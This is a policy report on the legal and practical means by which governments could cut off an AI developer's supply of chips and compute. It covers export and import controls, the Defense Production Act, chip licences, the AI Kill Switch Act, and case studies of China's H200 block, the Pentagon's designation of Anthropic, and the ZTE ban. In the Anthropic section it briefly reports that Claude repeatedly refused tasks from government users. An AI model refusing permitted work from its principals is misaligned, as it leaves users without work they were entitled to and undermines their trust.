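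Such a listing covers shipments addressed to the developer. But most racks go to a server manufacturer's plant in Mexico or to a cloud company, and the exporter may not know who will end up using them. Taiwan could require end-user statements, as export authorities often do, but it would depend on companies in other countries to keep to them.

South Korea also licenses exports of strategic goods, but it is in a weaker position because it supplies only a component. SK Hynix's memory goes into chips for Nvidia's customers in general, and nobody can say in advance which developer's data centre a given memory stack will end up in. Seoul could reduce the supply of accelerators to everyone by withholding memory, or it could ask Nvidia to promise that none would reach a particular buyer, which would leave enforcement to Nvidia.

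Washington could ask either government for help, but it would rarely need to for an American target, because it can talk to Nvidia directly. A foreign host state has more use for allied controls. If France wanted to restrain Mistral, for instance, Taiwan could refuse to let the chips leave before they entered the European market, where goods move freely between countries.

The Match Act, a bipartisan US bill, would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to Eastland's *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). After a period of negotiation, the administration would have to apply American controls to foreign companies' sales. Lawmakers softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission instead. The bill controls new equipment and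 maintenance separately, and a government withholding accelerators would also have to decide whether to treat the two separately. But the bill's legal basis for these controls is that the goods are going to China, and there is no comparable basis for controlling goods going to California.

### Priorities and allocations

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to sales inside the United States. Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fill them before any others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that using Title I requires findings that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires those findings only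 for controlling a material's general distribution in the market.

A priority order would put a developer further back in the queue. If the Defense Department ordered 100,000 accelerators, Nvidia would have to deliver them first, and another customer would wait. But the government would have to want the chips for itself, and Nvidia would decide which customer's delivery to postpone. The order would need to be very large to hurt one particular developer, and most of the damage might fall on other customers.

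An allocation order could be far more precise. Federal rules describe three kinds: one requires a supplier to reserve capacity, another caps the amount of a material available for a particular use, and the third requires a person to take or refrain from an action. An order telling Nvidia not to supply a named developer would fit the third kind. Since the act also covers services and facilities, a cloud company could in principle receive a similar order.

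The same rules let officials use allocation only after priority orders have proved inadequate to meet defence needs, and an allocation must not make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that took chips from one firm for safety reasons, with no defence programme needing them, would be hard to reconcile with either condition. The government could try to get round these conditions by declaring that it needed the firm's chips for its own AI work.

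A formal order under the Defense Production Act, unlike a private request, protects the vendor from liability for damages if it breaks other contracts to comply. The developer would have to sue the government instead of Nvidia. The president can't use the act to take chips the developer already has, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

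Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, though a few provisions, including the protection from liability, are permanent. The temporary provisions lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to January 2026 and, in the annual defence bill, to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill extends them further, to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Trump signed that bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Title I will lapse on 11 December unless Congress acts again.

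A longer-term replacement, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031. It would also make the act harder to use against a developer by limiting the priority and allocation powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August.

### Supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department can also block purchases of foreign information technology inside the United States, under rules based on the same emergency law as sanctions. It has to find that the product comes from a company owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, and that it poses an unacceptable risk. The department used this power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. A review normally takes up to 180 days and gives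 the companies involved a chance to respond.

The list of adversaries includes China and Russia but not Taiwan, so the rules do not cover a rack just because it was built in Taiwan. They might still cover Chinese optical parts or power equipment in the data centre. The Next Web mentions a draft ban on Chinese equipment in data centres, which would apply to all operators and do most harm to those with the fewest alternative suppliers.

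A supply chain risk designation, which the Defense Department applied to Anthropic in 2026, restricts the use of a supplier's products in government contracts but does not by itself stop a chipmaker from selling to that supplier.

### Pressure without a statute

An administration may not need a formal order if the vendor will do what it wants. Nvidia depends on Washington for export licences and for the tariff exemptions that keep its products cheap in the United States. A call to its chief executive could delay delivery of a developer's racks more quickly than any of the procedures above, and would leave no decision for a court to review.

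Trump's dealings with Nvidia in November 2026 are some evidence of his influence over it. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned on 12 November after revelations about an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. The directors had ruled out his return. *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Trump made the case for it in public, sent officials to talk to them over a weekend, and then said that the board had done "what we wanted to do".

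The episode involved no chip deliveries and, as far as those accounts go, no legal order. It shows that Nvidia's board will reverse a major decision at the president's urging. But this was an easy request, since Huang was a successful chief executive and the stock market soared at the news. Refusing to supply a customer worth billions of dollars a year would cost Nvidia money and expose it to a lawsuit for breach of contract. A closer parallel is the agreement under which Nvidia gave the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China, because the company gave something up, although it gained a market in return.

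Informal pressure has a legal limit too. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their speech. The case concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop a gun-rights group. A developer could use this ruling if it had criticised the government before its chips stopped arriving, but it would have to prove that officials had pressured its supplier.

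### Import approval outside the United States

In China, the authorities can make each company's chip purchases depend on their permission. The Foreign Trade Law lets the government restrict or ban imports on national security grounds through published lists and licences. For advanced foreign chips, as in the H200 case, the government has relied largely on unpublished instructions. Regulators summon companies and tell them what to buy, or require them to explain why a domestic chip won't do, while customs officers hold back goods that lack approval.

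This form of control makes it easy to single out one firm. Officials can approve one company's order, attach conditions to another's and leave a third unanswered, and they can change these decisions without amending a rule. An affected company has little chance of a remedy. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, but not over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and a company that has received only a spoken instruction has no document to challenge.

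In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act 1939 lets ministers prohibit or regulate imports by order. A 1954 order, still in force, bans all imports without a licence, but a general licence permits nearly everything. A minister could in principle remove accelerators from the general licence and decide applications individually. A firm refused a licence could ask a court to review the decision, and ministers would have to justify it as a proper use of the power.

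France has less freedom because the European Union sets tariffs and import rules for all its members, but EU law allows a member state to restrict imports on grounds of public security. Mistral could challenge such a restriction in the French courts, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Mistral could also have its machines delivered to another member state and use them from Paris over a network.

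### Picking out one firm

Most import powers apply to goods rather than buyers, and one developer's accelerators are the same as another's. An H100 that Nvidia sold to a bank will train a language model just as well as one it sold to OpenAI. A ban on deliveries to one developer therefore has to cover its subsidiaries and every later sale of the chips, so the state needs power over domestic trade as well as imports.

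A developer that rents its chips is harder still to single out. Neither the customs form nor the rack has to show which customer will use the machine, and a cloud company such as Microsoft may not know either, because it can move customers between machines from day to day. If the state blocked a fixed share of the cloud company's imports, the company would have less capacity for all its customers, and it could respond by giving the targeted developer more of what remained.

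To withhold chips from a developer that rents them, the state has to restrict what the cloud company may provide. For example, it could forbid the company to sell the developer more capacity than the developer already uses. This would come close to stopping resupply while leaving the developer's current capacity running. The government would need usage records to enforce the cap. It would also have to decide whether to cap chips or computing power, since moving a developer from H100s to the same number of Blackwell chips would increase its compute several times over.

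US policy towards China shows how easily chip controls can miss companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Chinese companies that may not buy Nvidia's best chips have been free to rent them in other countries. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule* describes a Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027, that reportedly plans to supply computing power to the Chinese company Tencent. The Commerce Department took a first step against such arrangements in November 2026, with a rule on access to clusters large enough to train advanced models, according to Eastland. That rule concerns Chinese customers, and Washington took years after its first chip controls to write it. To impose a similar rule on an American customer, the government would have to turn to the Defense Production Act or ask Congress for a new law.

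End-use declarations might help a state block a developer whether it owns its chips or rents them. Importers who claim the Section 232 exemption for data centres already have to state how they will use the goods. White & Case notes that the instructions do not explain how to prove such a claim, but in other cases Customs requires documents on actual use. A stricter form could require importers to name every large customer and promise not to serve the blocked developer. Customs would then be regulating a cloud company's business for years after the hardware was imported, and the company could argue that import law does not give Customs that power.

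Targeting a single firm also raises constitutional objections. Congress may not pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without trial. It can name a firm for preventive reasons, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that named TikTok, though that case concerned the app's Chinese ownership and free speech. Executive action must meet similar tests of fairness. In 2025, federal trial judges blocked four of Trump's orders against individual law firms because they found the orders retaliatory.

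The government would have the best chance in court if it wrote a general standard, such as a limit on new compute for developers that fail a safety audit, and then applied it to the only firm that failed. Writing the standard and carrying out the audit makes this approach slower. The developer can also regain its chip supply by passing, which may be what the government wants.

### Chips that need a licence to run

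Some proposals would build the control into the chip instead of applying it at the border. Under a renewable licence, an accelerator would run at full speed only while it held a valid digital certificate. The chip would check that the licensing authority had signed the certificate and that it had not expired. If the check failed, the chip would slow down or not start. The authority could restrain a developer by not renewing the licences for the developer's chips.

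Refusing to renew chip licences would work far faster than withholding new hardware. Suppose each licence lasts 90 days and renewal dates are spread evenly. If renewals stop, half the developer's licensed chips go out of use in 45 days and the rest by day 90. If the developer lost chips only through hardware failures, at 9% a year, it would take more than seven years to lose half of them.

The check would not cover chips already in service unless their makers could add it through a software update that owners could not refuse. But a fast-growing developer's old chips soon make up a small part of its compute. If its compute triples every year, chips bought since the rule began provide two-thirds of it after one year and eight-ninths after two.

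Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters of an early plan for rules that would track exported chips and stop them from starting up without a proper licence. The bill he went on to co-sponsor, the Chip Security Act of May 2025, keeps only the tracking. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves a later study to consider measures such as slowing a chip down. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require licences to operate advanced processors and have each chip check its own licence.

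The Chip Security Act is close to passing. In early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent it needed agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, according to Eastland, so all three will probably become law.

The tracking rules would not apply to a developer's American data centres. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee approved in March, which covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking that those chips are where they should be. The department could choose regular inspections or have each chip transmit its location over a network. Rehman, who says she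 has no legal training, points out that announced inspections give smugglers time to move the chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. The announcement supports Foster's account on location tracking, but it does not test whether a chip can enforce a licence against an owner who controls the building and wants to evade the licence.

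The table compares the main proposals as they stood in early December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Would it reach chips in US data centres? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks or inventories for advanced chips abroad | No | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access | No | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
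| Foster's licensing bill | Make advanced chips check for a valid licence to operate | Possibly; no text yet | Planned for 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Homeland Security Department order an AI system to slow down or stop | Indirectly, by ordering the developer to stop | In a House committee since July 2026 |

Even Foster's licences would not by themselves stop a developer from renting chips. Each licence applies to a chip, and a cloud company may use the same chip for a hospital and a developer on the same day. The authority would have to license the cloud company on condition that it kept the developer off its machines, and then check that it did. Licensing also concentrates risk, because anyone who stole the signing key or took over the renewal servers could disable, or secretly authorise, a large part of the country's computing.

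The AI Kill Switch Act would instead regulate the developer directly. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After a serious incident, the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a developer that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would not cover incidents during structured testing or systems that a developer keeps for its own use, including its most capable model if it runs that model only for internal research.

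## Have governments cut off their own AI firms, and what followed?

China and the United States have each taken steps that resemble cutting off their own AI developers. China has kept most of the Nvidia H200 chips meant for its technology companies out of the mainland in order to promote Chinese chips. In February 2026 the US defence secretary ordered every company that works with the military to stop doing business with Anthropic, because the Defense Department wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Anthropic's models. Neither government was trying to slow AI research, so the two cases are better evidence of what officials can do than of what happens to a developer that loses its supplies.

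### How China held back the H20 and then the H200

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, a chip with reduced performance to comply with US export rules. The US government halted sales in April 2025 and agreed that summer to let them resume. Chinese officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the chip might contain a back door, which Nvidia denied. In August, officials pressed ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to hold off on H20 orders, according to press reports, and Nvidia soon told some suppliers to stop work on the chip.

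In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US Treasury taking 25% of each sale. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told clearing agents that H200s could not enter the country. Other officials called in technology companies and warned them not to buy the chips unless necessary.

That wording left room for exceptions, but for months few chips got through. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites an earlier Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had received approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s. The approval probably came from Beijing, but it led to few deliveries. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers by May. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports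 that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also found that more companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible.

Beijing began to relent in July. The technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

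In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, relaying a Financial Times report, calls these the first meaningful deliveries to the mainland since Trump's decision eight months earlier. Each purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

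By November about 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Hong Kong belongs to China but runs its own customs, so chips can arrive there without entering the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 over the previous few months. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and the delivery figure from one, so both may be fairly inaccurate.

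Since an H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong would come close to SpaceXAI's entire compute at the end of 2025. The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips. Even if it approved that many and all of them came from the stockpile, more than 400,000 would stay outside the mainland.

### Rationing by purpose and place

Beijing allowed companies to train models on the H200s but wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. The H200, especially with Nvidia's software, has abilities that Chinese chips have yet to match, and these help most in training. Steering inference towards Chinese chips gives domestic chipmakers a large market without asking the country's leading developers to train on weaker hardware.

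An inspector would have trouble checking that a company kept to this rule, because the same chips can both train models and serve customers. But scarcity removes much of the need for enforcement. A company with only 10,000 H200s, and plenty of other chips that can serve customers, has its own reasons to save the H200s for training.

A government that wanted to restrain a developer would probably want the opposite rule, allowing the firm to serve customers but not to train more capable models. The developer would then gain by secretly moving chips from serving customers to research. China's rule suits the companies, so China's experience is little evidence of whether officials could enforce a rule that goes against their interests.

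Officials also restricted where companies could keep the chips. The Financial Times reported that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, but that Beijing wanted most of them kept off the mainland and directed buyers towards Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware says Hong Kong can't power them, so companies may own chips there that they can't use. At the earlier estimate of about 140,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, the 600,000 chips in storage would need roughly 430 megawatts, not counting cooling and networks.

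### What the companies did instead

Some H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Three people told Reuters that the quantities were small but did not say how many chips were involved. By the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $900,000, according to Sen in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, or about $112,000 per GPU, including its share of the server.

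Beijing was not responsible for all of that increase. H200s became scarcer everywhere in 2026, as the steep rise in American rental prices showed. A year earlier, Washington was also still blocking exports of the chip, so the starting price already reflected US restrictions. The Chinese prices also come from a single person, but they do suggest that leakage was too small to meet demand. Sellers were still offering servers with Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China, for more than 20 million yuan, so buyers could apparently get banned hardware at that price.

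ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed much larger orders for less powerful hardware that complies with US export rules. They ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. These figures are for orders, not deliveries, and Beijing could refuse the cards entry. In September 2025 it reportedly told companies to stop buying an earlier Nvidia card made for China.

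Chinese chips were another option, even for training. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, says that the developer Zhipu AI trained its advanced GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. She mentions this only in passing and doesn't say how much longer or more expensive the training was than it would have been on Nvidia's hardware. She counts GLM-5 among five major Chinese models released within about a month in early 2026. These releases came just after the January customs instruction, but they don't show that it did no harm, because the developers had probably trained the models on chips they already had.

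Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, as Tencent reportedly plans to do in Malaysia. Sen reports that Nvidia has asked its data-centre partners to get at least 51% of their cloud revenue from customers outside China. A data centre could meet that condition and still sell nearly half its capacity to Chinese firms.

### Why the Chinese case says little about damage

China's example shows that a state can stop nearly all legal imports of a particular chip for months without publishing a rule, then decide which companies may import chips, how many and for what purpose. Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero before August. He was describing the combined effect of American and Chinese restrictions, but by then the US had licensed the H200 and the Chinese government was the main obstacle.

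The harm to the developers is much harder to measure. If a firm received no new chips of any kind for the eight months between Trump's decision and the first deliveries, while its rivals tripled their compute each year, its compute relative to theirs would fall to 48% of its starting level. ByteDance and Tencent surely lost less than that from Beijing's decision, because they could get Chinese chips and overseas capacity during those months. They were also falling behind American developers because US export controls denied them Blackwell chips. Isolating the effect of the import block would require knowing how many H200s each company would have bought and what it used instead, and the companies have not published those figures.

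Beijing's aim also affected how long it kept foreign chips out. It wanted strong developers as well as strong chipmakers, so a shortage of training hardware gave it a reason to let some chips in. A government trying to restrain a developer would see the same shortage as a sign that its policy was working.

### The order against Anthropic

The American dispute began over a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

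At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its remaining restrictions on Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

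The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the designation. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He gave his own department up to six months to stop using Claude.

Three days later, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a memo. He wrote that the usage limits would restrict the military more than the law required, and that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions. He also warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

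Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

### Why the order would have reached chips

Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell cloud services to the US military. Renting out servers, selling accelerators and leasing data centres are all commercial activities, so Hegseth's order, as worded, made each of these companies choose between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

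The order also applied equally to new deliveries and existing services, so a cloud company that obeyed it would have had to switch off capacity Anthropic was already using. The effect would have been much closer to ending a renter's contracts than to stopping new deliveries.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, saw this on the day of the order, which he thought "almost surely illegal". Axios' *Former Trump official* quotes him calling it "attempted corporate murder" and saying that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to divest from Anthropic if Hegseth got his way. He was talking about their investments (Amazon's had grown from $8 billion to nearly $70 billion), but an order broad enough to forbid a shareholding would also forbid a cloud contract.

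### What the statutes allow

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply chain risk, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. One cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a defence procurement law, and the other cited the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Duffy says the government had never publicly designated a company under the first law. It had publicly used the second only once, in 2025, against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis, and only for intelligence contracts.

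Both laws protect the government from dangerous products. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain national security information systems, and FASCSA covers what the government and its contractors use in government work. The laws therefore apply to what Anthropic sells to the state, directly or through contractors. Hegseth's order also purported to cover what other companies sold to Anthropic, including chips.

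| Action | What it claimed to stop | Legal basis | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | No statute cited | California court found it retaliatory |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | All business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military | None, as the government conceded | California court ruled it unlawful |
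| Section 3252 designation | Supply of Anthropic's products for national security systems | Section 3252 | California court ruled it unlawful |
| FASCSA designation | Use of Claude in the Defense Department's systems, including by contractors | FASCSA | Appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

At a hearing in March, government lawyers said that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. They later asked the California court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the authority to order it. But he had never withdrawn the order, and a government lawyer would not agree to an injunction against it. The court pointed out that the department could enforce the order quietly by denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

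That possibility matters more to chip suppliers than the weak legal basis. A cloud company that is confident of winning in court may still decide that one customer isn't worth risking its military contracts.

### The courts disagree

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because the two laws send challenges to different courts. A federal district judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended both directives and the section 3252 designation. The injunction took effect on 2 April, and the next day the agency that manages much of the government's purchasing restored its access to Anthropic's products.

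The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The United States had been at war with Iran since the end of February. All three judges on the panel signed the order, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts it.

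On 27 August the California court gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, does not apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had not explained why milder measures would fail, and the risk assessment came from the official negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules named a different official.

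By then the government had dropped much of its original case. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access the model once the military had installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might supply a corrupted update. The court replied that many software vendors could do the same and that the department tests each new version before using it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

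The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users gave it.

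The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that this does not require bad intent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. The law firm criticizes the ruling and asks whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by threatening to cut off a government customer that didn't pay.

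The California judge found that Anthropic's public criticism drove the government's actions, while the D.C. majority found that the failed contract talks drove them. The majority also accepted that the war justified acting without a hearing first, but the California judge saw no emergency.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

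Even if the government wins again, the ruling would be a poor precedent for withholding chips. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing what the government chose to let its own department and contractors use for government work, and judges give it a lot of discretion over such choices. An order that stops Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic would regulate a deal between two private companies. The harm also would not be "relatively contained", because a developer without compute could not sell its services to anyone.

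The California judgment requires the government to give a domestic company notice and a chance to answer before designating it, unless there is real urgency. If courts applied the same rule to cutting off a developer's chip supply, the developer could use the notice period to acquire as much hardware as possible.

### Did any supplier stop?

No chip or cloud supplier is known to have stopped serving Anthropic because of the order, but customers did pull back. Federal agencies began cancelling within hours, and many defence contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

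Anthropic had to prove serious harm in the California case, so it had a strong reason to tell the court about any supplier that had cut it off. The harms described in the judgment include lost revenue, damaged reputation and nervous investors, but not lost computing capacity. A supplier might still have delayed a shipment or put off signing a contract without this becoming public.

Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, which rules out a lasting cut-off, though a half-year total might not show a few weeks of disruption in March. By mid-2026 the company was also renting capacity from SpaceXAI, whose parent company, SpaceX, launches satellites for the US military. The injunction came early enough that it is unclear what suppliers would have done if the order had stayed in force.

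The dispute could still reduce Anthropic's compute indirectly, by leaving it less money to rent chips. The company has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, and the government has pointed out that the company's valuation rose. But even one billion dollars in lost revenue would equal about a ninth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year.

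### How the two cases compare

American officials moved faster than Chinese officials. Hegseth's order took effect on the day he posted it, and some agencies dropped Claude that evening. But he was asking companies to give up a valuable customer, and they could wait to see whether a court would intervene. Chinese officials didn't need the supplier's cooperation, because customs officers could hold the chips at the border. Border control therefore takes longer to hurt a firm but is much more dependable.

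Beijing also had finer control than Hegseth, because it approved each purchase separately. Hegseth's order named only Anthropic, but it was all or nothing. It would also have punished the company's suppliers and customers, and his department still needed Claude. By April, other parts of the US government were discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

No Chinese technology company is known to have challenged the import restrictions in court, whereas Anthropic got a hearing and an injunction within a month. How much a lawsuit protects a developer depends on whether the court suspends the measure while the case goes on.

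Suppose that the US government had issued a lawfully written order stopping only new chips, that the developer was otherwise in Anthropic's position, and that its rivals tripled their compute each year. If a court suspended the order after 34 days, the time between Hegseth's announcement and the day the injunction took effect, the developer's compute relative to its rivals' would have fallen to about 90% of its starting level. If the court refused to suspend the order, as the D.C. Circuit did, and took until 25 September to rule on an order dated 3 March, the figure would be 54%, even if the developer then won its case.

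## What do cut-offs of foreign firms show about how long the damage takes?

When governments have cut off foreign firms, the damage has taken from days to years to appear, depending mainly on how fast each firm used up supplies it could not replace. The United States cut off three Chinese companies between 2018 and 2020, and Western governments cut off Russia's airlines in 2022. These cut-offs went further than the two earlier cases, which don't show how long a thorough cut-off takes to hurt a firm because Anthropic kept its suppliers and China's technology companies could buy other chips.

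### Firms that need new parts for everything they sell

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms networks, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran and North Korea. It accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, and the US Commerce Department suspended a seven-year export ban on condition that the company broke no more rules. ZTE then claimed to have disciplined staff who had in fact received their full bonuses. On 15 April 2018 the department activated the ban.

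The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* denied ZTE goods, software and technology covered by US export rules, and servicing (installing, maintaining, repairing, modifying or testing equipment).

American parts made up only 10% to 15% of ZTE's production costs, according to an analyst quoted by The Star (2018). But its phones needed Qualcomm's processors and its networks needed American optical parts. ZTE held enough chips for about a month of production, or two months counting its agents' supplies, according to Asia Times (2018).

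On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) reported that the company's "major operating activities" had ceased. The Los Angeles Times (2018) wrote that ZTE had essentially run out of inventory. But the order also barred ZTE itself from using or selling American items covered by the rules, so the company may have had to stop while it still had parts in its warehouses. If so, a shortage alone would have taken longer than 24 days to stop it.

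Most of ZTE's 75,000 employees had nothing to do, while the company spent an estimated 80 to 100 million yuan a day on running costs, according to TechCentral. Some customers backed out of agreed deals. On 2 July, with the ban still in place, the Commerce Department allowed maintenance of ZTE's existing networks and phones until 1 August, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). A state can therefore treat servicing and new supplies separately, even under one order.

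The ban ended on 13 July, after 89 days. To get it lifted, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. It also accepted a team of monitors for ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

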